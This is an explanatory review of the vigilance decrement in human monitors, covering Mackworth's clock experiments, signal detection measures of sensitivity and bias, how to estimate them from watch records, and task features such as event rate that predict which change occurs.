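# Vigilance decrement in monitoring: response bias, loss of sensitivity and the design of oversight

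## What the vigilance decrement is and the three ways detections can fall

The vigilance decrement is the fall in the share of signals a person detects as a monitoring session goes on. It affects people whose job is to watch for something rare, such as radar operators, air traffic controllers, factory inspectors and hospital staff who monitor patients' vital signs. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s and have found it on a wide range of tasks, though its size varies.

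The decrement is a practical problem for anyone who runs a monitoring operation. For example, an inspector catches most of the faults on a production line in the first quarter of an hour and noticeably fewer an hour later, although the faults have not changed. She may have grown reluctant to stop the line for a doubtful case, become worse at telling a fault from a harmless mark, or been thinking about something else while the fault went past. The right remedy may depend on the cause. A reminder that missed faults are expensive should help if she has become too reluctant to stop the line, but it will not do much if faults and harmless marks have begun to look alike to her.

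A watch is one unbroken session of monitoring. A signal is an event that the monitor should report, and every other event is a non-signal. The hit rate is the share of signals that the monitor reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals that the monitor reports.

### Mackworth's clock experiments

Research on the vigilance decrement began during the Second World War. British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that marked German submarines, and they missed more blips the longer they watched. The National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection* points out that the crews had extensive training and strong reasons to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and in 1948 he published a set of experiments with a simulated display, the Clock Test.

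The display was a 6-inch pointer that moved in a circle on a plain white surface, one step each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo reports about 12 in half an hour, so about one movement in every 100 to 150 was a signal. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

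In the National Academies account, detection accuracy dropped by about 10 per cent after the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the fall drastic, which seems too strong for a loss of that size. Later studies found a similar curve. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared the results of 37 studies of simple visual signals. The loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes when the signal was static, but larger when the eye had to move or adjust. Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. He also complained that investigators averaged their results over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes. Since most of the loss comes in the first half-hour, such blocks hide the steepest part of the curve. An organisation that compares only the first hour of a shift with the second could miss much of the decrement.

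Mackworth also found conditions that restored performance. Participants recovered fully after the half-hour break. In another version of the experiment, participants watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting lowered their overall performance, but detections rose sharply when the only message came, after an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of about 75 years of research, reports that feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decrement. Briefing participants to be on high alert and expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display supposedly entered a danger zone, after an hour, made no difference.

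The telephone message both interrupted participants and encouraged them to try harder, so we cannot tell from the experiment which part worked. Klein and Feltmate class it as an interruption, and they report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Shalev describes the message as motivating. The recovery after a break is a clearer finding. The clock and the skips were the same before and after the break, so the loss must have been a temporary change in the observer.

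### Signal detection theory

For about fifteen years, most researchers followed Mackworth in counting detections and paid little attention to false alarms. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent admitted that he had neglected false alarms because he took them for guesses. If they were guesses, the experimenter could use their rate to estimate how many correct reports were lucky guesses and subtract those. Broadbent's newer data did not fit this assumption, but they did fit signal detection theory, which other researchers had developed for the study of perception.

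The theory treats detection as a decision about uncertain evidence. Each event gives the monitor evidence of some strength, such as how much a movement of the pointer looked like a double step, and this strength can be plotted on a horizontal scale. Non-signals mostly give weak evidence, but a few look suspicious, so they form a bell-shaped curve towards the left of the scale. Signals form a second bell-shaped curve further to the right. Where the curves overlap, the same evidence could have come from either kind of event. Gawron (2019) explains in *The Watching* that detection in this region depends on a decision as well as on the senses. The monitor needs a cut-off, a vertical line on the scale, and reports every event whose evidence falls to the right of it. Signals to the right of the line are hits, and those to the left are misses. Non-signals to the right are false alarms, and those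 to the left are correct rejections.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off. It is zero when the cut-off is halfway between the curves, and higher values mean that the monitor requires more evidence before reporting. Response bias is the monitor's tendency to report or not to report, as measured by the criterion. A conservative shift is a rise in the criterion.

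Even specialists could confuse these two quantities. Klein and Feltmate recount that a participant at the 1961 symposium described observers who made fewer false detections and more correct ones with practice from one day to the next. The participant supposed that Broadbent would call this a more stringent criterion. Broadbent disagreed and drew the curves on the blackboard. A stricter criterion would have reduced correct detections as well as false ones. Since the observers had improved on both counts, the two curves must have moved apart.

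A conservative shift can be reasonable, even though it makes observers miss more signals. Gawron explains that the best cut-off depends on how often signals occur and how serious misses and false alarms are. The rarer the signals, the higher the cut-off should be. The National Academies review suggests that observers may raise their cut-off during a watch because they get a more realistic idea of how rare signals are.

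### Three changes behind the same hit rate

The hit rate alone does not identify the cause of a decline, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at the start of a watch the two curves have the same width and stand 2.5 standard deviations apart, with the cut-off a quarter of a standard deviation above the halfway point. The monitor reports 84 per cent of signals at first and 69 per cent an hour later. Any of the three changes in the table would produce that fall.

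| State of the monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 6.7% |
| Higher criterion (cut-off up by half a standard deviation) | 69% | 2.3% |
| Lower sensitivity (curves only 1.5 standard deviations apart) | 69% | 15.9% |
| Lapses (18% of events pass without attention or report) | 69% | 5.5% |

When the criterion rises, the monitor reports signals less often, so hits and false alarms both fall. False alarms here fall to about a third of their earlier rate.

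When sensitivity drops, hits fall relative to false alarms. False alarms rise in the table because the cut-off stays the same distance from the halfway point between the curves while the curves move closer together. A monitor who kept false alarms steady at 6.7 per cent would reach the same hit rate with a smaller loss of sensitivity.

A lapse is an event on which the monitor's attention is off the task, so the response does not depend on what the display shows. If the monitor reports nothing during lapses, hits and false alarms fall by the same proportion. Klein and Feltmate point out that Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, when they wrote about the observer's decision whether to attend to the display at all. To see a signal, a person has to turn the head and eyes towards it and bring it into focus. But the decrement also appears in hearing and touch tasks, which need no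 such adjustments, so attention can presumably wander while the body stays in position.

Lapses make the other two changes hard to measure. In the last row of the table, the curves and the cut-off stay where they started whenever the monitor is attending. Yet an analyst who put 69 and 5.5 per cent into the usual formulas would conclude that sensitivity had dropped from 2.5 to 2.1 and that the criterion had risen from 0.25 to 0.55. Klein and Feltmate make the general point that a stretch of the watch without responses is difficult to distinguish from a conservative shift combined with a loss of sensitivity.

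The false-alarm rate therefore helps, but it may take a great many events to show a difference. Out of 100 non-signals, the cautious monitor in the example wrongly reports about two and the lapsing monitor five or six, a gap that chance alone could produce.

Researchers disagreed from the beginning about which change causes the decline in detections. In two of the first experimental papers to apply signal detection theory to vigilance, both published in 1963, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a more conservative criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity.

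### What the theory does not explain

Even a reliably measured rise in the criterion does not explain why the cut-off moved. Gawron lists signal detection theory among the explanations of the decrement, but several others on the list could produce the same shift. One is that trainees usually see many signals in a short time, so they may begin real work expecting too many and then adjust when the watch turns out to be quiet. Another is a vicious circle in which a cautious monitor misses weak signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious still. Gawron concludes that research has not clearly separated the rival theories.

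The choice between them affects which remedy to use. If training created the false expectation, presenting fewer signals in training should reduce the decrement, and Gawron reports that it did in newly trained operators. The measured criterion alone would not have suggested that remedy.

The two curves are also a simplification. Broadbent later questioned whether they are normal and equally wide, whether people can place all their evidence on a single scale, and whether observers are always rational.

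### Sleepiness, poor detection and over-trust

The vigilance decrement is not the same as drowsiness, although drowsy monitors also miss signals. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) distinguish vigilance from arousal, the body's general state of wakefulness, and from alertness, the psychological readiness to respond that goes with it. Unlike the other two, vigilance is directed at something in particular, a specific rare event, and a person can stop monitoring for that event while wide awake. The states do affect each other, and Klein and Feltmate include falling asleep among the ways a monitor may stop attending. Still, Gawron notes that newly trained operators show a much larger decrement than experienced ones even though they seem more motivated and aroused, which is hard to explain if the decrement is only a matter of arousal. A rough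 check is whether misses follow the time of day or the time since the watch began, because alertness changes slowly with the body's daily rhythm, whereas half an hour of rest undid the loss in Mackworth's experiment.

A high number of misses does not prove a decrement either. The National Academies review describes experiments by Adams and his associates in which participants monitored between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. Over several hours their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed signals throughout. Shorter watches would probably do little for such people, who may need a clearer display or fewer sources to monitor. To distinguish a decrement from consistently poor detection, researchers need to know how well a person detects the same signals when fresh and prepared. Teichner found that they had seldom measured this properly.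 In some studies participants did far better during the watch than in the test meant to establish their normal level.

Over-trust in automation is perhaps the easiest of these to mistake for the decrement, because in many workplaces a machine now does the first round of detection and a person checks its work. Someone who over-trusts a machine checks it less carefully than its error rate warrants, typically because it has been right so often. That person may want very strong evidence before contradicting the machine, or may hardly look at all, so the misses can resemble those of a tired observer late in a watch. But over-trust depends on what the person believes about the machine and can be at full strength in the first minute of a watch, whereas the decrement depends on time spent watching. Mackworth's participants had no machine to detect signals for them, and their performance still declined.

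One person can have both problems. According to the National Academies review, automation has moved people from active control to supervision, and the old difficulties of vigilance return when a system malfunctions and the supervisor has to notice. A break may restore the supervisor's attention, but it does not correct a mistaken belief in the machine's reliability. Showing the supervisor the machine's actual errors may correct that belief, but detections could still fall over the next two hours.

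## Estimating sensitivity and bias from the record of a watch

An organisation can estimate a monitor's sensitivity and criterion from four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), as long as it knows what she missed as well as what she reported. The calculation is easy, but collecting enough reliable counts is much harder, mainly because signals are rare.

### Counting the four outcomes

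The analyst first decides what counts as one event, such as one bag in baggage screening or one step of the pointer on Mackworth's clock. The definition has to stay the same throughout the watch, because the false-alarm rate depends on how the analyst counts the non-signals.

The analyst then establishes which events were signals, without relying on the monitor's own reports. If a factory counts a fault as real whenever the inspector reports one, every report becomes a hit and her false-alarm rate is zero by definition. Later tests of the product or a second examination can show independently whether there was a fault.

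Next he divides the watch into periods, ideally before seeing any results. Most of the loss comes in the first half-hour, so the opening period should be short, perhaps 10 or 15 minutes. A period that short contains few signals, but he can combine results from the same period across many watches by the same person. The signals should be equally hard to see in every period. If the most cluttered bags always arrive at the end of a shift, detections may fall then even if the screener stays attentive.

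Finally he counts the hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections in each period and works out the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F.

### The formulas for d′ and c

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point that has that proportion of the area under a normal curve to its left, where the curve has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) is 0; z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645. In Excel the function is NORMSINV.

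Suppose a monitor has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Since 80 per cent of the signal curve lies to the right of her cut-off, the cut-off is 0.842 standard deviations below the middle of that curve. Only 5 per cent of the non-signal curve lies to the right of the cut-off, so the cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle of the non-signal curve. The distance between the two middles, d′, is therefore 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 standard deviations. The halfway point between them is 1.24 standard deviations above the middle of the non-signal curve, so the distance from the halfway point up to the cut-off, c, is 0.40 standard deviations.

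A rate of exactly zero or one has no z-score. One common correction is to add 0.5 to both the hit count and the false-alarm count, and 1 to both the number of signals and the number of non-signals, before computing the rates.

### Two monitors with the same hit rate

In an invented example, Ann and Ben both screen bags. They perform identically early in the watch, and both miss more signals late in it. The table shows their counts for 200 signals and 4,000 non-signals in each period.

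| | Early (Ann and Ben alike) | Late, Ann | Late, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 160 | 130 | 130 |
| False alarms | 200 | 71 | 469 |
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.117 |
| z(H) | 0.842 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −2.103 | −1.189 |
| d′ | 2.49 | 2.49 | 1.57 |
| c | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| β | 2.7 | 8.5 | 1.9 |

Ann's d′ has not changed, but her criterion has more than doubled. Ben's d′ has fallen by more than a third, and his criterion has not changed.

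The difference matters if a supervisor wants to restore the original hit rate. Ann could return to 80 per cent by accepting the 5 per cent false-alarm rate she had at the start. Ben could reach 80 per cent only by reporting about 23 per cent of harmless bags, because his two curves now overlap more.

The last row of the table is β, an older measure of bias that many vigilance studies report instead of c. It is the height of the signal curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the non-signal curve there. A value of 1 is neutral, and higher values mean greater reluctance to report. The formula is β = exp{½[z(F)² − z(H)²]}, which equals exp(c × d′), so β can change when sensitivity changes even if c does not. Ben's β falls from 2.7 to 1.9, and an analyst who looked only at β would conclude that Ben had become more willing to report, although his cut-off is as far from the halfway point as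 before. *Vigilance and Signal Detection Theory* (See, Warm and colleagues, 1997) compared five measures of bias in three vigilance experiments and found β inadequate and c the most effective. Readers of older studies should therefore be careful with a reported change in β, especially where d′ changed too.

### Unequal curves and confidence ratings

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to test this, because two such curves can always be placed to fit both rates exactly.

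If the curves are not equally wide, a change of criterion alone can look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the non-signal curve is 1.28 times as wide as the signal curve. A monitor who raises her cut-off by half a standard deviation of the non-signal curve lowers z(F) by 0.50 but z(H) by 0.64, so d′ drops by 0.14 although the curves have not moved. This is much smaller than Ben's loss of 0.91, but it could be mistaken for a mild decrement. More data would not remove the error, which would remain in every period.

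In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated recognition memory experiments in which the conditions had the same true sensitivity but different criteria. A sound measure of sensitivity should have differed significantly between conditions only 5 per cent of the time, but the usual measures, including d′, differed more often than that. They expect the same problem in other tasks where people judge one item at a time, which would include most watches, though they did not simulate a watch.

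To check the widths, the analyst needs several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from the same monitor. These can come from confidence ratings, where the monitor rates each event, say from 1 (certainly not a signal) to 6 (certainly a signal), instead of answering yes or no. The analyst computes H and F counting only the 6s as reports, then counting the 5s and 6s, and so on down to 2. Each step corresponds to a more lenient cut-off, so six ratings give five pairs of rates. Plotted with false-alarm rates on the horizontal axis and hit rates on the vertical axis, the pairs trace a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC.

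With such a curve for each period, the analyst can separate bias from sensitivity without relying on one cut-off. Late in the watch, a monitor like Ann would stay on the same curve but move down it towards the bottom left corner. Ben's whole curve would sink towards the diagonal, where the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate and the monitor is only guessing.

If the analyst converts both rates to z-scores, the curve becomes a straight line when both distributions are normal. Its slope, s, is the width of the non-signal curve divided by the width of the signal curve, so a slope of 1 means equal widths. For other slopes, Levi and colleagues recommend a measure called d_a, which came close to the correct 5 per cent in their simulations. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* gives its formula:

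d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

When s is 1, this is simply d′.

Stanislaw and Todorov analyse invented ratings of 50 signals and 25 non-signals. The same observer's d′ ranges from 0.84 to 1.86 across the five cut-offs. They attribute this to unequal widths of the signal and non-signal distributions, because the line through the five points has a slope of 1.28. But d_a, which takes the slope into account, varies just as much, from 0.87 to 1.98. Much of the scatter probably comes from having so few non-signals. Ratings therefore need large counts too, and the analyst should fit one line to all the points rather than rely on any single one.

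Researchers have collected ratings during watches. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1965 experiment by Broadbent and Gregory in which a light flashed every 3.5 seconds and participants answered yes or no to every flash and said whether they were sure. In a later experiment by Raja Parasuraman, participants rated 15 or 30 sounds a minute on a four-point scale.

However, answering every few seconds is a different job from sitting in silence until something happens. Jerison made a related objection when a colleague suggested changing the task so that observers would make more false alarms. He thought the change might remove the features that made the task useful for studying sustained attention. A workplace can compromise by asking for a confidence rating only when the monitor makes a report. This preserves the quiet stretches of the watch, although the ratings then trace only the stricter end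 of the curve.

### How many signals a comparison needs

Ann and Ben had 200 signals in each period, about one event in 21. Few real monitors see so many. The usual formula for comparing two proportions shows how many the analyst needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of signals in each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For hit rates of 0.80 and 0.65:

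n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 135

If one event in a thousand is a signal, an analyst needs about 135,000 events in each period to get 135 signals. At one event every two seconds, that is 75 hours of monitoring per period. Comparing 20 minutes early in each watch with 20 minutes late in the same watch would therefore take 225 watches, or about a working year at one watch a day. Detecting a smaller decline, from 0.80 to 0.75, would take about 1,090 signals in each period.

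These figures are minimums because the formula assumes that detections are independent. Misses that cluster, as they would if attention wandered for a minute at a time, provide less information than the same number spread evenly.

False-alarm rates are easier to estimate precisely, because non-signals are plentiful. About 100 non-signals per monitor would be enough to tell Ann's late false-alarm rate from Ben's, and about 490 in each period would be enough to show that Ann's had fallen from 5 per cent. Real differences are often smaller and so need more non-signals, but a monitor who sees 30 events a minute gets through 490 in under 20 minutes.

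Estimates of d′ from small samples are very imprecise. Schwarz (2021), in *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, notes that applied studies often use only 10 or 20 signals per person and condition. In his example, an observer sees 14 signals and 14 non-signals, and reports 10 of the signals and 4 of the non-signals. The d′ is 1.13, with a standard error of 0.50. Two estimates this imprecise would have to differ by about 1.4 to be significantly different, and Ben's large loss was only 0.91. The precision also depends on the criterion. A more lenient observer with 13 hits and 9 false alarms has nearly the same d′, but the standard error rises to 0.61 and Schwarz can no longer rule out that the observer is guessing. A conservative shift during a watch can likewise make late estimates less certain than early ones.

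Laboratory researchers can get more data by choosing a task in which performance declines quickly. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, recommend one in which most images appear for 800 milliseconds and the signals, a tenth of all images, appear for 1,120. Earlier studies using the task found a decrement within three minutes, so an experimenter can repeat the whole watch many times in one session. By my count, each three-minute run contains about 22 signals, and 13 runs would give roughly 135 in each half. But a decline over three minutes may not have the same cause as one over half an hour, and the task in a workplace is already set.

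### Missed signals that nobody discovers

Even 225 watches may not be enough if misses go undetected. Opening the bag usually reveals a false alarm, but a missed signal may leave no trace, in which case it is recorded as a correct rejection.

Undiscovered misses are missing from the record, which inflates the hit rate and can hide a decrement completely. Suppose a monitor detects 80 of 100 signals early in the watch and 65 of 100 late. If the organisation learns of all 20 early misses but only half of the 35 late ones, the recorded hit rates are 0.80 and 0.79. This could easily happen in a factory where a second inspector checks the morning's output more thoroughly than the afternoon's.

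The organisation could re-examine a random sample of the events the monitor did not report. But if one event in a thousand is a signal and the hit rate is 0.65, fewer than one in 2,500 of the unreported events is a missed signal, so an audit of 1,000 would usually find none.

### Planted signals

Planted signals solve both problems, because the organisation decides how many there are and knows where each one is. An airport could, for example, insert the image of a knife into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and record whether the screener stops the bag. If each 20-minute period contained three planted signals, it would take 45 watches instead of 225 to provide the 135 signals that the comparison requires.

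For a fair estimate, planted signals should look like real ones and come at unpredictable times, in equal numbers and of equal difficulty in each period. If screeners can recognise an inserted knife by its sharp outline, the hit rate for planted signals will be a poor guide to how often they detect real knives. Difficulty also affects the statistics. Klein and Feltmate cite advice from Swets and Kristofferson, who reviewed the field in 1970, to use signals weak enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2 and to aim for false-alarm rates above 2 per cent. An organisation can easily make planted signals this weak, but if its real signals are much more obvious, it will be measuring a harder task than the one its monitors do.

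Planting signals can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. With 600 events per period and a natural rate of one signal in a thousand events, three planted signals raise the signal rate about sixfold, to 0.6 per cent. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which participants looked for a slightly larger disc in a row of six. As the share of rows with a target rose from 2 to 36 per cent, both hits and false alarms increased. Monitors who see many planted signals may therefore be less reluctant to report a signal than they would be on an ordinary watch. Planting one signal per period would raise the rate only to about 0.27 per cent, but the comparison would take 135 watches. I expect most organisations would still prefer to plant one signal if they want to measure the criterion itself.

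Feedback also complicates the estimates because it can reduce the decrement, but someone has to tell the screener that the knife was not real before she calls the police. The organisation can at least give the same feedback in every period and limit it to what safety requires.

### Continuous displays, practice and group averages

Some displays have no separate events to count. A sonar operator who listens to steady noise may raise six false alarms in an hour, but the analyst has no number of non-signals to divide by. The analyst can cut the hour into intervals and treat each as an event, but d′ then depends on the interval length. With a hit rate of 0.65, ten-second intervals give a d′ of 2.51 and two-second intervals give 3.10. Such values are useful only for comparing periods divided in the same way, and it is safer to report false alarms per hour as well.

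The analyst also has to decide how long after a signal a response still counts as a hit. Klein and Feltmate mention a study in which people responded more slowly to signals as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on. If the time limit is too short, some late responses to signals will count as both misses and false alarms, so slower responding will look like a loss of sensitivity.

An experimenter can avoid the effect of the criterion with a forced-choice task, in which the observer must pick out a signal presented alongside one or more non-signals. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the share of correct choices then measures sensitivity alone, provided that the observer does not favour one position. The task is a good test of whether sensitivity has fallen, but it does not measure the monitor's reluctance to report, and monitors on real watches rarely face such a choice.

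Practice can hide a decrement. If learning raises a new screener's d′ by 0.3 during her first watch while time on watch lowers it by 0.3, the record will show no change. Parasuraman gave his participants practice before the measured session, which reduced this problem whether or not that was his purpose. With workplace records, the analyst can leave out the first few watches or compare several days. Learning should carry over to the next day, while a loss from time on watch should disappear after a night's rest.

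Averages over people can be just as misleading. If the analyst adds Ann's and Ben's late counts, the hit rate is 0.65 and the false-alarm rate 0.0675, which gives a d′ of 1.88 and a c of 0.55. The pair seem to have lost some sensitivity and become somewhat more reluctant to report signals, but neither of them changed in that way. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining people's data only when their sensitivity and bias are comparable. The analyst should therefore compute d′ and c for each person first. If there are too few signals for that, he can say that the group's detections fell but not why.

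## Predicting which change to expect from the kind of task

An organisation may need data from hundreds of watches to measure a change in its monitors, and the designer of a new monitoring job has no such data. Between 1963 and 1995, researchers tried to predict the change from the features of the task. Their results mostly agree that the criterion rises during a watch on almost every kind of task. Sensitivity falls on only some tasks, and the rules for identifying those tasks are unreliable.

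### The conflict of 1963

Broadbent and Gregory's first experiments used both sounds and lights as signals, and they concluded that time on watch made people more cautious. But Klein and Feltmate point out that the share of signals detected did not fall in these experiments. They are therefore weak evidence about the cause of the vigilance decrement.

Jane Mackworth and Taylor had stronger evidence for a loss of sensitivity. They used a clock whose hand moved continuously except for brief pauses, which were the signals. White marks divided the clock face into five-second intervals, and participants could report a pause only when the hand passed a mark. Their d′ fell during the session, even when they knew how the signals were distributed. It also fell in a forced-choice version of the task, so growing caution could not explain the result.

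In Jane Mackworth's *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* (1965), a group watched a clock of this kind for an hour. They detected 70 per cent of the pauses in the first ten minutes and 44 per cent in the last ten, while their false-alarm rate was 1.4 per cent both times. By the usual formulas, d′ fell by about a quarter, from 2.72 to 2.05. If only the criterion had changed, the false-alarm rate would have dropped to about 0.2 per cent.

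Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the two teams disagreed. Klein and Feltmate suggest that the rate of responding may have mattered, since Mackworth and Taylor's participants responded every five seconds and Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less. Later experiments make this unlikely. In their 1965 experiment with a flashing light, Broadbent and Gregory had participants respond after every flash and again found no fall in d′. The same year, Jane Mackworth reported that d′ still fell over the hour in two groups of housewives who responded whenever they saw the hand pause, by about 0.4 in one group and 0.65 in the other.

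She ran this experiment to check whether the five-second intervals had produced the earlier result. Since d′ on a continuous display depends on the interval the analyst chooses, she calculated it twice, first assuming one decision every five seconds and then one every fraction of a second. The values of d′ changed a good deal, but in most groups the fall during the watch stayed about the same. The largest difference was in the second group of housewives, whose d′ fell by 0.65 with the short interval and 0.86 with the long one.

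Broadbent and Gregory offered another explanation, that sensitivity falls only when the task requires difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate consider this highly unlikely because Mackworth and Taylor found a loss on both easy and hard versions of their task, with d′ ranging from 3.0 down to 1.0, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range. This objection is not decisive, because a pause can be easy to tell from steady movement and still require the eyes to follow a moving hand for an hour. Teichner also found larger losses where the eye had to move or adjust.

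Event rate turned out to be a more useful explanation. In a later experiment Jane Mackworth used flashes, as Broadbent and Gregory had, with an occasional brighter flash as the signal. d′ fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. Broadbent and Gregory's light had flashed only about 17 times a minute, whereas the moving clock hand could pause at any moment and so needed constant watching. In 1971 Broadbent accepted that sensitivity could be expected to fall at high event rates. He expected only a rise in the criterion for brief signals at low event rates.

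But a high event rate did not always produce a fall in d′. Jane Mackworth also compared her continuous clock with Norman Mackworth's original, which moves in 60 steps a minute, and found that d′ fell only with the continuous clock.

### How often researchers found a loss of sensitivity

John Swets, who had helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed this evidence with Kristofferson in 1970. They found more than ten studies in which d′ did not fall and six in which it clearly did. Mackworth, Taylor or both had conducted all six, using the continuous clock each time. The case for a loss of sensitivity therefore depended heavily on one piece of equipment.

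Swets returned to the question in 1977 and reviewed about 30 newer applications of the theory, roughly half of them in industry. He concluded that a loss of sensitivity was not very likely with typical displays. The criterion consistently became stricter, which often accounted for the whole decline in detections and nearly always for part of it. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent.

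A loss of that size matters, but it would be hard to find in workplace records. Suppose a monitor starts, like Ann and Ben, by detecting 80 per cent of signals with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If her d′ falls by a fifth and her criterion stays the same, her hit rate drops to about 72 per cent and her false-alarm rate rises to about 8 per cent. An analyst would need about 490 signals in each period for a good chance of detecting the fall in her hit rate.

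### Rare signals and the rise in the criterion

The signal rate is probably a designer's best guide to how far the criterion will rise during a watch. In *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) used a separate group for each of the five signal rates in their experiment with rows of discs. Each group watched for 40 minutes, with a new row every two seconds. The analysis suggested that the signal rate affected the criterion but not the ability to tell the discs apart.

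Hits and false alarms both rose with the signal rate, so the criterion must have been more lenient where signals were common. Designers should therefore expect monitors to be most reluctant to report a signal when signals are rarest. Klein and Feltmate describe the opposite shift, "from liberal to conservative as signal probability increased", but this seems to be a slip, because it conflicts with the hits and false alarms they report.

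Hits and false alarms both tended to decline during the experiment's 40 minutes, and d′ did not change. The criterion rose slightly, and rose more in the groups with fewer signals.

In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig proposed an explanation called probability matching, in which people adjust how often they report a signal until they make about as many reports as there are signals. New monitors usually overestimate how common signals are, so they report too many at first. As they learn the real rate, they report less often. Because they cannot perfectly tell signals from non-signals, they then make fewer hits as well as fewer false alarms.

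Ann's invented results fit this pattern. Early in the watch she made 360 reports (160 hits and 200 false alarms) for 200 signals, and late in the watch she made 201. Ben made 599 reports late in the watch, about three times the number of signals, so probability matching would not explain his decline. An analyst can check this in any record that includes false alarms and a reliable count of signals.

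Craig examined 30 published studies and found this pattern in many of them. Early in the watch participants made more reports than there were signals, and the two numbers moved closer together as the watch went on. Klein and Feltmate regard this as strong evidence that probability matching is a major cause of the rise in the criterion. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, a commentary on a later dispute, give it less weight. They say that Craig saw the effect as an unfortunate result of poor training, and do not think it is typical of vigilance tasks.

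These two readings are compatible if poor training causes the initial overestimate and experience then corrects it. If so, a monitor who already knew the true signal rate would show little or no decrement. But she would also be cautious from the start, so she might miss as many signals in the first ten minutes as an untrained monitor misses in the last ten.

Probability matching also implies that hit rates fall sharply when signals are very rare. Ann ended with a hit rate of 65 per cent when about one event in 21 was a signal. If only one event in a thousand were a signal, a monitor with the same d′ of about 2.5 who matched her rate of reports to the signal rate would detect only about 25 per cent of the signals. This figure is calculated from the theory, not observed. The lowest signal rate Baddeley and Colquhoun tested was one in 50, and nobody can match a rate accurately after seeing only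 one or two signals.

### Parasuraman's rule

Event rate had explained some of the differences in sensitivity, but not all. In 1977, Parasuraman and Davies sorted the published tasks by event rate, whether the task was visual or auditory, whether there were one or several sources to watch, and the kind of comparison the observer had to make. Parasuraman developed the analysis in 1979 and concluded that only the event rate and the kind of comparison mattered.

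In a successive task, the observer compares each event with a standard held in memory. See's (2014) review, *Vigilance*, gives the example of Norman Mackworth's clock, where the observer has to remember how far the hand moves in an ordinary step. In a simultaneous task, such as picking out the brighter of two lights shown together, everything needed for the judgement is in front of the observer.

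Parasuraman's rule was that sensitivity falls only when a task is successive and has a high event rate, meaning at least 24 events a minute. Even then, it may not fall. Both conditions make demands on memory, since the observer has to remember the standard and use it again every few seconds.

He tested the rule with sounds. In the simultaneous task, each event was a short burst of noise, and the signal was a 1,000-hertz tone within the noise. In the successive task, each event was a 1,000-hertz tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. Each of four groups did one of the tasks, at either 15 or 30 events a minute, for three 15-minute blocks after practice.

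He presented about one signal a minute at the slow event rate and two at the fast rate. With the same number at both, signals would have made up a smaller share of events at the fast rate, which alone might have made participants more cautious. He estimated d′ from ROC curves based on participants' confidence ratings.

Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, so the criterion almost certainly rose in all of them. Only the group with the successive task and the high event rate also lost sensitivity.

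The two tasks differed in more than memory, however, because only the simultaneous one required participants to find a signal in noise. Parasuraman's second experiment dealt with this by using pairs of flashing lights. In the successive task, the signal was a slight dimming of both lights, which participants could notice only by remembering the usual brightness. In one simultaneous task, only one of the lights dimmed, so the other served as the standard. In another, a small circle appeared in the centre of one light. Hits fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only in the successive one. (Klein and Feltmate give the rate in the successive task as 30 flashes a second, which is probably a slip for 30 a minute.)

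Comparing one dimmed light with two gives good evidence for the role of memory, since the lights and the kind of change were the same. The rule also fits much of the earlier research. Detecting Broadbent and Gregory's brighter flash was a successive task with a low event rate, and d′ did not fall. Baddeley and Colquhoun's discs came 30 times a minute, but the other discs in the row showed the normal size, so the task was simultaneous, and d′ did not fall either. On the continuous clock, observers had to compare the movement with a remembered speed at every moment, and d′ fell.

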